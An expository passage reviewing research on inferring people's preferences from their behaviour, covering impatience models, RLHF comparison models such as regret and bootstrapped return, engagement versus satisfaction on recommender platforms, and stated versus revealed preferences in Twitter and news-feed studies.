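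An observer who knows the other numbers can work backwards from the walkers' choices to the value of the café meal, $c$. The naive walker set off for the café, so $c/8$ must exceed 0.7, and she gave in at the shop door, so $c/5$ must be below 2. Her $c$ is therefore between 5.6 and 10. The sophisticated walker took a detour, so her $c$ is between 7 and 10, because above 10 she could have walked straight past the shop. A doughnut is worth 1 in total, so both walkers preferred the café, even though the naive walker ate a doughnut.

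Evans and colleagues infer the preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error together, so several explanations can remain possible. For example, the longer route also passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and the walker may not have known, she might have been heading there and settled for the café. In another test, a walker chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The model gave a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café. A model without this kind of impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and could explain the café trip only as random error.

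To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues gave people the same evidence. They told 120 participants that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the café. Participants then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the direct route and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. Another 71 people saw a single trip without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned a false belief or an ordinary preference, such as liking one doughnut branch better, more often than temptation. The model gave its three highest scores to the same three types of explanation as people did.

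Fifty people saw the three trips with two doughnut stops, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59%, but weak evidence that the model matches people's judgments. If each person gave one answer, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, twice the margin in the paper, so the true figure could easily be below half. The result is better evidence that people don't simply count choices. If they did, most would have said the walker preferred doughnuts.

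Human judgement is a reasonable check on inferences about lunch choices, but it doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The model's inferences match people's partly because the researchers gave it assumptions that people already hold. One of those assumptions is that the walker's real preference is the one she would have without discounting, so eating the doughnut counts as a mistake. Infante and colleagues' customer Joe, who thinks in the cafeteria that small pleasures matter too, might reject that assumption. The method also covers only the weaknesses that its designers thought of. If Alice orders burgers from habit and the model allows only impatience and false beliefs, it will misclassify the habit as impatience, a false belief or a preference. Evans and colleagues list more realistic settings, and a better standard than people's inferences, as priorities for further work.

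### What a comparison measures

A learner that asks people to compare options directly must still assume something about how they compare them. When people compare short clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the usual assumption is that they judge each clip by the sum of the rewards within it, known as the partial return. But the judges who liked clips of climbing in *Montezuma's Revenge* seem to have been looking ahead to the key.

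*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, uses a delivery game that makes the alternatives easier to compare. A van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal and the best plan is to drive straight there. In one clip, it makes three moves directly towards the goal, and in the other it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins.

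| What people are assumed to compare | How to score a clip | Detour for coins | Straight towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Add the rewards within the clip | −1 | −3 |
| Regret, with its sign reversed | Subtract the shortfall from the best possible play | −4 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | Add the rewards within the clip to the reward expected afterwards | −1 + 41 = 40 | −3 + 47 = 44 |

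Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who judges by partial return would choose the detour about 88% of the time, while someone who judges by regret would choose the direct clip about 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model in 2022 and found that it fitted people's actual choices better than the partial return model did.

Regret compares each action with the best one available, and a learner that uses it normally assumes that the person knows which action is best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people often don't know this. Suppose someone wrongly believes the detour ends next to a shortcut, one move from the goal. She expects 49 more points from there, so the detour scores 48 for her and she prefers it. A learner that correctly models the route as having no shortcut, and assumes she knows there is none, will infer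 that she values something about the detour itself and will send the van there.

Bootstrapped return allows for her mistake. It scores a clip as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for each action $a_t$ in each state $s_t$, and $V$ is the future reward the person expects from the clip's final state, $s_T$. The learner estimates both, so it can explain her choice by assigning a high $V$ to the end of the detour without changing $r$. This way, $r$ captures her goals and $V$ captures her beliefs about how to reach them. When two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels out and the comparison depends only on $r$.

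Marklund and Van Roy prove an alignment theorem for this model under two conditions. First, a single reward function over states and actions expresses the person's preferences between possible long-run futures. Second, she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. She must use the same picture of how the world works for every clip, and in that picture, where a clip ends can't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. If both conditions hold, some $r$ and $V$ will fit her choices between clips, and any such $r$ also expresses her preferences between long-run futures. Both results hold even if her picture of the world is wrong.

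The condition about the long run excludes people who think that one clip leads into a trap that the other avoids. This is a serious restriction because many important choices have irreversible consequences. The method also assumes that people pick the clip they prefer more than half the time, which rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner and people who reliably lapse. If Alice picks the burger in most comparisons because she is always tired when asked, bootstrapped return will record the burger as her goal, since it corrects for false beliefs but not for weakness of will.

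The evidence for the method so far comes from simulated choosers. On a five-by-five grid, Marklund and Van Roy created two choosers who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the learner recovered the shared goal from either set of choices. The learner needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce its typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place.

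Bootstrapped return is also fairly safe if people judge by partial return, which is the special case where $V$ is zero everywhere. But if they judge by regret and have false beliefs, none of the three models recovers their goals. These differences matter less for most current language-model training, because people usually compare single answers, and the three models then largely coincide. They would matter more if people judged an assistant on long, multi-step tasks.

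### Training people to fit the model

If a learning method assumes that people compare clips in a certain way, its designers can change the method or how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach. They taught participants the rules and points of the delivery game, so they knew what a correct judgement would be, and then asked them to compare clips. In each experiment, the researchers tried to get some participants to compare clips by partial return and others by regret, and did not try to influence a control group.

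In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw each clip's regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither number. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. Each person compared between 35 and 50 pairs. Both displays moved people's answers towards the intended model compared with the control group ($p < 0.01$ in each case). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the p-value doesn't measure how large the shift was. The researchers also trained reward functions on each group's answers and counted how often these led to near-optimal play, meaning more than 90% of the possible improvement over random moves. Displaying either number made near-optimal play more common at every amount of data tested except the largest, where the partial-return group only matched the control group.

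Displaying the correct numbers can't work outside an experiment, since a developer who could do so would already know the reward function. So Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also taught people to calculate the numbers themselves. Ten people in each group practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs. Training in either regret or partial return again produced answers that fitted the intended model significantly better, but only training in regret led to near-optimal play more often. Training in partial return gave comparatively poor results despite the better fit.

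The effects were weaker when people learned the method in the delivery game and then used it in a new game about a spaceship. Training in partial return still changed their answers, but training in regret had no significant effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and people trained in it said they had more trouble concentrating. The control group's answers were also already close to what regret would predict, so training had less room to bring answers closer. Simply rewording the question asked during each comparison had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

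Such interventions measure a preference better if people already have a settled one, and otherwise reshape their answers. In the delivery game, people had a settled preference because the researchers had told them how many points each outcome was worth. Training could change only how they turned those points into a choice.

Alice has no table of points for dinner. If an assistant asks which meal she enjoyed more, she may say the burger, and if it asks which was the better decision, she may say the salad. Both answers could be sincere. Training her to answer one of these questions would make her answers more consistent, but the developer would have chosen which question counted. That can be a good choice, and survey designers make similar ones. The choice is riskier when she has no settled view, like the students whose valuation of a mug depended on how the experimenters asked, because training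 might create the consistency that the model was supposed to find.

Even without training, people may answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would teach an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of.

Training people in partial return gave poor results, but a developer who checked only whether their answers fitted the model would have counted it as a success. For real preferences, a better check would be whether the learned reward predicts something the training didn't influence, such as how untrained people choose or what the trained people say they are glad of months later.

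### Choices that narrow the possibilities

Some choices reveal much more about preferences than others do. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell find that uncertainty can make it easier to identify the preference behind a yes-or-no decision. For example, a doctor who thinks that missing a case of a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person should treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 10%.

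A doctor can make two errors: missing a case and treating a healthy patient. If she were certain of every diagnosis, she would treat the sick and send the healthy home however she weighed these errors, so an observer couldn't learn her trade-off from her choices. But if she treats a patient with a 12% chance of disease and not one with an 8% chance, she must think that missing a case is between about 7 and 12 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The more cases she sees near her threshold for treatment, the fewer decisions an observer needs to estimate the trade-off. Laidlaw and Russell also show that, under further conditions, an observer can recover her exact trade-off from uncertain cases even if she doesn't make the best possible use of the evidence.

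This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor tries to avoid both kinds of error. The observer also needs to know how likely the disease was in each case. If the doctor privately believed that the patient with a 12% chance of disease had a 40% chance, the observer could infer much less about her priorities from the same decision.

Economists have worked on similar problems for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) reviews what they and machine-learning researchers can now establish. The basic difficulty is that a person's behaviour provides too little information to determine both her beliefs and her preferences. If she faces ten situations with two options in each, her behaviour consists of only ten independent probabilities. Her beliefs about which situation will follow each choice involve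 another 200 probabilities, and her preferences add more unknowns.

Researchers therefore restrict the problem. They often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct, and treat the rate at which people discount the future as known. They must also restrict the rewards, commonly by fixing the reward of one option in each situation, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Under these assumptions, and the usual one about random variation in choices, an observer can calculate every other reward exactly. But if the fixed value is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error from the data.

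An undetected error can matter a great deal when circumstances change. Write $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. For any function $h$ that assigns a number to each situation, the reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

produces exactly the same behaviour as $r$. The added terms shift credit between earlier and later steps without changing which plan is best. In Alice's case, a learner might give credit for each salad, or only for a good blood test several months later. Both could explain a month of salads. If a new drug then improved her blood test whatever she ate, the first reward function would predict more salads and the second might not.

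Observing someone in different environments helps to separate such explanations. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant, provided that the consequences of actions differ enough between them. They assumed that people pursue their rewards rationally, apart from random variation, so their result doesn't remove the ambiguity about planners.

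In some settings, an assumption about rewards is easy to defend. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that the players want to win the game. Others studied readers of serialised fiction by setting the reward for giving up on a story to zero. Systems can also be useful without fully identifying the rewards. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. The review also cites proofs that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data.

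Rational expectations would be a poor assumption for the walker who didn't know that the noodle shop was closed. Most of these results also assume that people are consistent over time, and Alice may not be. Another month of orders from the same app would probably not show whether she is. Her orders when every meal takes an hour to arrive might be more informative. If she switches to salad, hyperbolic discounting becomes a more likely explanation for the burgers than a steady taste for them. The observer would still need a reason to treat the salad as her considered preference.

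## Separating impulse from considered use in engagement data

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before he notices. His host might conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the host to an online platform that judges what people want by how much they consume. They assume the platform tries only to make its users happy. The platform can still make users worse off, because it treats engagement as a revealed preference. The type of food also matters, since a guest who emptied a bowl of salad might want more.

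### A user with two systems

Evans and colleagues attributed a walker's stop at a doughnut shop to impatience. Kleinberg and colleagues use a simpler model suited to a feed, where temptation can return with every item. They divide the user into two decision-makers, system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user continues to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 is forward-looking and also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may keep the user there longer than she would like.

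Four quantities determine what happens:

- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- $v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- $W$ is the value of what she could be doing instead, for each item she watches.

System 2 stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each of these is worth $v - W$ to her. After that she gets nothing more from the content, but she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This overrun lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs her $W$. Her expected utility from a session is therefore

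$$\frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}$$

and the expected number of items is

$$\frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Let $W$ be 1 and $v$ be 2. With $q$ and $p$ both at 0.8, she watches on average five items she wants, for a gain of 5, and then four she doesn't, for a loss of 4, which leaves her with a utility of 1. Now suppose $q$ is 8/9 and $p$ is 0. The session still averages nine items, but she wants all of them, so her utility is 9. A platform that looks only at average session length can't tell these cases apart.

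Suppose the platform then tries to lengthen sessions by choosing more moreish content, with $q$ still at 0.8:

| Moreishness, $p$ | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Every increase up to 5/6 would look like a success in an experiment that measured session length, even though the user was getting less and less from the app. Sessions are longest at 5/6, where her utility reaches zero, and beyond that she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

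Moreishness can sometimes benefit the user, because more gripping content may also be better. If each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that $v = 2 + p$, the user's utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at $p \approx 0.55$. It then falls to zero at $p \approx 0.9$, where sessions peak at between 14 and 15 items. This user would be worse off on a platform that removed all tempting content than on one that kept some of it.

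The layout of a page can increase moreishness without any change in the content. Each video thumbnail on a page is another chance to trigger system 1. If each has an independent 20% chance, a page with five has a 67% chance. A site that chooses the number of thumbnails to maximize session length therefore tends to show more than is best for the user. There are exceptions, because a user with better options can also become more selective about when to stay.

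### When engagement misleads without any impulse

Even a user with perfect self-control can spend more time on content that gives her less utility. Suppose $p$ is 0 and a user wants to learn how to fix a tap. A pair of short, clear videos with $q$ at 0.5 and $v$ at 4 gives her a utility of 6. A rambling series with $q$ at 0.9 and $v$ at 1.5 keeps her for ten videos on average and gives her a utility of 5. She watches more of the series because it takes longer to cover what she wants to learn, not because she is hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish or, as here, slower to satisfy her and less valuable per item.

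Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model users who always choose the option best for them. In their model, everyone likes popular content moderately, while a few people love niche content and the rest dislike it. A platform that measures only whether users choose something has little reason to find out who loves niche content.

For example, suppose that popular content is worth 1 to everyone, and niche content is worth 99 to 1% of users and −1 to the rest. If the platform offers two popular items at a time, users choose one of them about 84% of the time. Finding the niche enthusiasts can raise that figure by at most 16 percentage points, and only for that 1% of users, even though it would give them content worth 99 instead of 1.

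Besbes and colleagues calculated the effect of showing each user one popular and one niche item until the user's choices suggested that the niche item was a poor match. For a platform that gives substantial weight to the future, this lowered engagement by 0.12% and raised utility by 53.4% compared with showing only popular content. These figures come from a stylised model, so they aren't estimates of what a real platform would gain. But they show that a gap between engagement and satisfaction is weak evidence of impulse. A platform that treated the gap as a sign of impulse might offer a break reminder to someone who needed better recommendations.

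### Telling the two sessions apart

Surveys could distinguish the two nine-item sessions from the first example. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing users' satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. When $p$ and $q$ are both 0.8, expected satisfaction is 1 however long the session lasts, because extra wanted and unwanted items cancel out. When $p$ is 0, expected satisfaction rises by 1 with every item. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. With $p$ and $q$ at 0.8, the average answer would be five items, which implies an overrun of four. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use the answers mainly to check whether engagement is a safe guide for a given type of content.

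A break reminder provides evidence without asking users anything. Suppose it interrupts system 1 and lets system 2 decide. If the platform places it before a randomly chosen item, it will catch a user who already wants to leave about 44% of the time in the first case, since four of every nine items are unwanted, and never in the second. Autoplay should have the opposite effect. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on the designer correctly understanding how the feature affects users, which the data alone can't establish. For example, an irritating reminder might drive away people who were enjoying themselves.

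The platform can also look at which users visit. If a better alternative raises $W$ from 1 to 1.5, the user in the first case expects a utility of −3.5 and stays away, while the user in the second case still expects 4.5 and opens the app. Their decisions about whether to visit distinguish the two cases, even though their sessions were the same length. This works because the model gives system 2 sole control over opening the app.

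### Return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) also bases its method on return visits but drops the assumption that system 2 alone controls them. It assumes that both systems can bring someone back, and that the effects of impulse fade faster. A gripping session might prompt another visit within the hour, while a useful one might make the user more likely to return for days afterward.

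They describe her visits with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists' aftershocks are a familiar example of events that come in such clusters. Her visit rate at time $t$ is

$$\Lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ a_1 d_1 e^{-d_1 (t - t')} + a_2 d_2 e^{-d_2 (t - t')} \right]$$

Here $\mu$ is her baseline rate and the sum covers her past visits, at times $t'$. Each visit triggers an average of $a_1$ further visits through impulse and $a_2$ through usefulness. These numbers depend on how well the content she saw matched her impulsive and considered tastes. The two effects fade at rates $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the method assumes that $d_1$ is larger. In most simulations, $d_1$ is 4 and $d_2$ is 1. If time is measured in days, 98% of the visits directly triggered by impulse come within a day, compared with 63% of those triggered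 by usefulness.

The method uses maximum likelihood to find the tastes, decay rates and baseline that make the observed visits most probable. The platform can then rank items by her estimated considered tastes alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the method will recover all these quantities if the two decay rates differ, the content she sees is sufficiently varied, and what the platform shows her does not depend on when she visited before. A recommender that adapts to her recent activity would break the last condition.

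Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated visits generated from the same model. The estimates improved with more data, and ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by the sum of both kinds of taste, their stand-in for engagement, achieved little more than half as much when the two were even slightly opposed. But when the effects of impulse and usefulness faded at the same rate, the method could not recover either set of tastes accurately, even with about a million sessions from one simulated user, far more than any real person could supply. They suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, which would help only if those users also shared tastes.

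Habit is a more serious problem. Agarwal and colleagues give checking a phone for notifications as an example of an impulsive response, yet people can do that every day for years. Their method labels whichever effect lasts longer as usefulness. Suppose a daily puzzle with a streak counter keeps people coming back for weeks after they have stopped enjoying it, while the benefit of a good documentary brings them back for only a few days. The method would then attribute the puzzle's appeal to considered preferences and the documentary's to impulse. A habit of opening the app whatever it shows might cause less error, because the method infers tastes from how return visits vary with content.

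*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) includes this kind of persistence in its model of visits, where a user's current visit rate depends partly on her previous one. If the rate falls by 10% after each visit, someone who gets nothing from her next five visits will still be visiting at 59% of her original rate. In the model, heavy use also depletes her interest, and breaks let it recover. Saig and Rosenfeld schedule breaks to maximise long-term engagement, which they describe as optimising for "sustainable habits". A well-timed break could therefore bring her back more often, but the extra visits wouldn't be evidence that she is glad to be back.

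Agarwal and colleagues accept that someone may keep returning to a platform that fails to meet her long-term goals, and they leave long-term addictive use out of their model. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, so they expect return visits generally to be a better guide to utility than clicks. That is plausible, but we can't tell from a correlation across many users which ones are returning from habit. Kleinberg and colleagues mention experiments in which people induced to stop using social media didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. These results suggest that regular use doesn't reliably indicate a benefit, but they don't show whether people were using social media out of habit or impulse.

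### Combining ratings with choices

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, take their second signal from ratings instead of return visits. They give each item two qualities for each user: enrichment, which is the value she gets from consuming it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. She chooses the option with the highest choice score:

$$\text{choice score} = c \times \text{enrichment} + (1 - c) \times \text{temptation}$$

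Her rating depends on a similar score, with a weight $f$ in place of $c$. The method assumes that $f$ is greater than $c$, meaning that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose $c$ is 0.25 and $f$ is 0.75, typical values in the simulations. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5. A cat video with those qualities reversed has the scores reversed too. If the platform knows both weights and both scores, it can solve two equations for each item's enrichment and temptation. If $c$ and $f$ were equal, the equations would be identical and ratings would add no information.

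In practice, the platform must also estimate the weights, which it can't do from one person's scores alone. For example, weights of 0 and 1 would fit the same documentary scores with an enrichment of 6.5 and a temptation of 3.5. Anwar and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that a few features of each item determine its enrichment and temptation for every user. Their estimator searches for features and weights that predict people's ratings closely, with a penalty whenever it gives a rejected option a higher choice score than the one the person picked.

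The method uses these estimates to recommend whatever is likely to leave the user best off, given what she might do instead. This may not be the most enriching item, because she may not choose it. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it four months later, unwatched. For someone tempted to gamble online, the best recommendation could be a popular science programme, which is less enriching than a lecture but more likely to hold her attention. For a student avoiding revision, it could be a video dull enough that she goes back to revising. The platform needs to know how enriching people's alternatives are on average, which Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring with brief surveys.

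In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than recommending by ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone. This held even when it estimated enrichment and temptation from past choices and ratings. But the simulated users all satisfied the assumption that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do.

The second test used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed plausible recommendations and choices from the times of the ratings. They also assumed that ratings measured enrichment perfectly. They then fitted the model, treated its estimates as the truth, and simulated 50 more rounds of film choices, in which their method again did best. The simulated tastes came from real ratings, but nobody asked the raters whether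 the estimated enrichment matched what they valued, so the result shows that the recommendations work if the estimates are right.

It is also unclear how often ratings are more considered than choices. Someone might give a worthy film five stars because she thinks she ought to admire it, and rate a comedy she loved much lower. The method would then count her wish to look serious as enrichment.

### Inferring the reasons behind behaviour

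A model could predict nine-item sessions perfectly without distinguishing a user who is enjoying herself from one who can't stop. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using formal models of human behaviour to "invert" it, working back from what people do to the values and beliefs behind it. In separate work, Kleinberg and others call the failure to do this the inversion problem. A system that models behaviour but not mental states may predict well while conditions stay the same, but the reasons for the behaviour matter once the system intervenes. For example, a break reminder would help the user who can't stop but only interrupt the one who is enjoying herself.

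Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies when a model includes mental states, because many combinations of goals and failings fit the same behaviour. The two-system model, for instance, can be used to infer preferences from behaviour only because it specifies in advance how each system acts. Its assumptions are easy to inspect, but they cover only a few possible reasons for a long session.

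Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, use language models to consider a much wider range of reasons. Their method works through records such as chat logs or screenshots in three steps:

1. A language model writes factual observations about each session. One example is that a user called Amy asked ChatGPT to make her draft more theoretically grounded, then rejected the result as too pretentious.
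2. A reasoning model groups observations that conflict or form a recurring pattern, and proposes a motive that would explain each group. An observation can belong to several groups. Juggling administrative tasks might suggest overcommitment when combined with volunteering for extra work, or procrastination when combined with unfinished priorities.
3. The model repeats the grouping on its own conclusions, to find motives that recur across days and settings. It keeps links to the evidence for each conclusion.

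The aim is to recognise, for example, that a student who has ChatGPT do her homework wants to learn the subject but has too many commitments. An assistant whose suggestions were based only on her behaviour would offer to do the next assignment, while one that accounted for this conflict might set aside time in her calendar for study.

Zhao and colleagues collected 174 ratings comparing their method's conclusions with those of an earlier system, the General User Model. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new method's conclusions averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's. They averaged lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72, although the researchers conclude that the extra depth did not reduce accuracy. The researchers also observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and proposed actions that an assistant could take for them. Across 140 ratings of 35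 tasks, actions based on the inferred motives addressed people's underlying needs significantly better ($p = 0.01$) and were just as useful immediately.

This is more direct evidence than simulations can provide, but it comes from few people over a short time. An accuracy rating also can't fully establish that a motive is real. Zhao and colleagues argue that people often struggle to put their needs into words, and such people may accept any flattering or plausible explanation. A stronger test would check whether the inferred motives predict what people do when circumstances change, such as whether the student studies once she has time.

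### Whether system 2 should have the last word

Knowing that the student wants both to learn and to finish quickly doesn't settle which wish the assistant should serve. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is a premise of the model, so fitting the model to more sessions can't confirm it. The premise also assumes that people have an inner rational chooser, which is disputed.

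The model gives no weight to whatever system 1 enjoys about the items, and this premise affects the user's calculated utility. In the session with $p$ and $q$ at 0.8, each of the last four items lowers her utility by 1. If each also gave her enjoyment worth 0.5 that she would count on reflection, the four items would lower her utility by 2 instead of 4, leaving it at 3. If the enjoyment were worth 1 or more, they wouldn't lower it at all. Session lengths would be the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from them how much her enjoyment should count.

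The model assumes that System 2 correctly estimates the value of a visit, but System 2 can also be wrong about what is good for her. A real person might plan every evening around work, underestimate how much rest she needs, and benefit from the half-hour she had planned to avoid. Anwar and colleagues define enrichment as whatever users genuinely wish to optimise, without attributing it to any particular inner self. This makes their method compatible with several accounts of considered preferences, but someone still has to decide which ratings or other signals measure enrichment.

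The best support for favouring system 2 comes from users who choose to limit their own use. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether more people voluntarily add break reminders as a platform increases engagement. Someone who sets a reminder to stop after five videos has indicated how she wants to use the app, and the platform can honour that without a theory of her real self. The evidence is much weaker for someone who has never set one, because she may be content with her long sessions or may not know that the setting exists.

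## Where stated preferences and behaviour disagree

A platform could ask a user who has never set a limit whether she likes what her feed shows her. If her answer contradicts her clicks, the two-system model gives a reason to trust the answer, since she had time to think about it. But she may have said what she thought she ought to say, or answered a question she had never considered. Recent studies of Twitter, a mock news feed and a news app show how hard it is to tell which signal is misleading.

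### Twitter's ranking and its users' ratings

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 US users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both sets, according to the 2023 preprint of the study. Users then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described the emotions it expressed and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

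Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. The company's own experiments had found that people spent more time on Twitter with this feed than with a chronological one. Users in the audit also rated the algorithm's tweets higher than the chronological ones, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The political tweets it chose expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Users said they felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

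The audit by Milli and colleagues measured users' stated preferences directly but didn't record what they clicked, so Twitter's ranking stands in for their engagement. The ranking is an imperfect substitute because the algorithm's predictions can be wrong and it may not have been designed only to maximise engagement. During the study, the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Twitter had created a special system to show people Elon Musk's tweets first. So a user who disliked a political tweet in her feed may never have been tempted to engage with it.

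The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user rated best out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

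If people favoured their own side only on impulse, a feed based on their stated preferences should have reduced that bias. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced this. Political loyalty may be more deliberate than racial or religious bias. Or the twenty tweets may have included few civil ones from the other side, since the algorithm had chosen about half of them for engagement. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties by whether a tweet was hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side, so the side effect isn't inevitable.

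People seem to lose little when a platform shows them fewer hostile posts. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile political posts down the feed didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Northwestern University (2026) describes a test of a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Users saw less toxic content and, according to weekly surveys, continued to enjoy the platform. These results suggest that, on average, the hostile posts weren't serving either stated or revealed preferences especially well, though some users may have missed them.

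### Coins and clicks

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) recorded people's own behaviour, though in an artificial feed, in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Each participant had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them instinctively. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy and highly partisan pages.

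Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but showed no such preference in what they engaged with. This result partly reflects how the researchers chose the sample. They wanted to learn how people explain the gap, so they kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news despite giving it one coin or none, and left out four who showed no such gap. The final sample of 20 therefore can't show how common the gap is.

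The threshold may also have been too generous. Dividing ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each post 1.25 coins. If the researchers applied the one-coin limit to each type of post, someone who liked all eight types about equally could have qualified by reacting to a single conspiracy post.

The two tasks differed in what they measured as well as in how much thought they required. Participants could react to as many posts as they liked, but any coin they spent on one post was unavailable for another. They reacted to show interest in a single post, and spent coins to show how much of their ideal feed should consist of similar posts. Someone can consistently open one conspiracy post out of curiosity and want almost none in their feed. One participant said that liking a conspiracy post had once brought a flood of similar ones, which suggests that the platform had mistaken interest in one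 post for a wish to see many.

In interviews, the same 20 people arranged a feed from 15 posts for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the posts by their original Facebook engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did ($p = 0.01$), and had more trustworthy sources near the top. Political variety was about the same in both.

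That seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, in which people's ratings filtered out posts from the other side. But Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked people to design a feed for someone else. People may value balance more in other people's feeds than in their own. The samples and posts also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the question.

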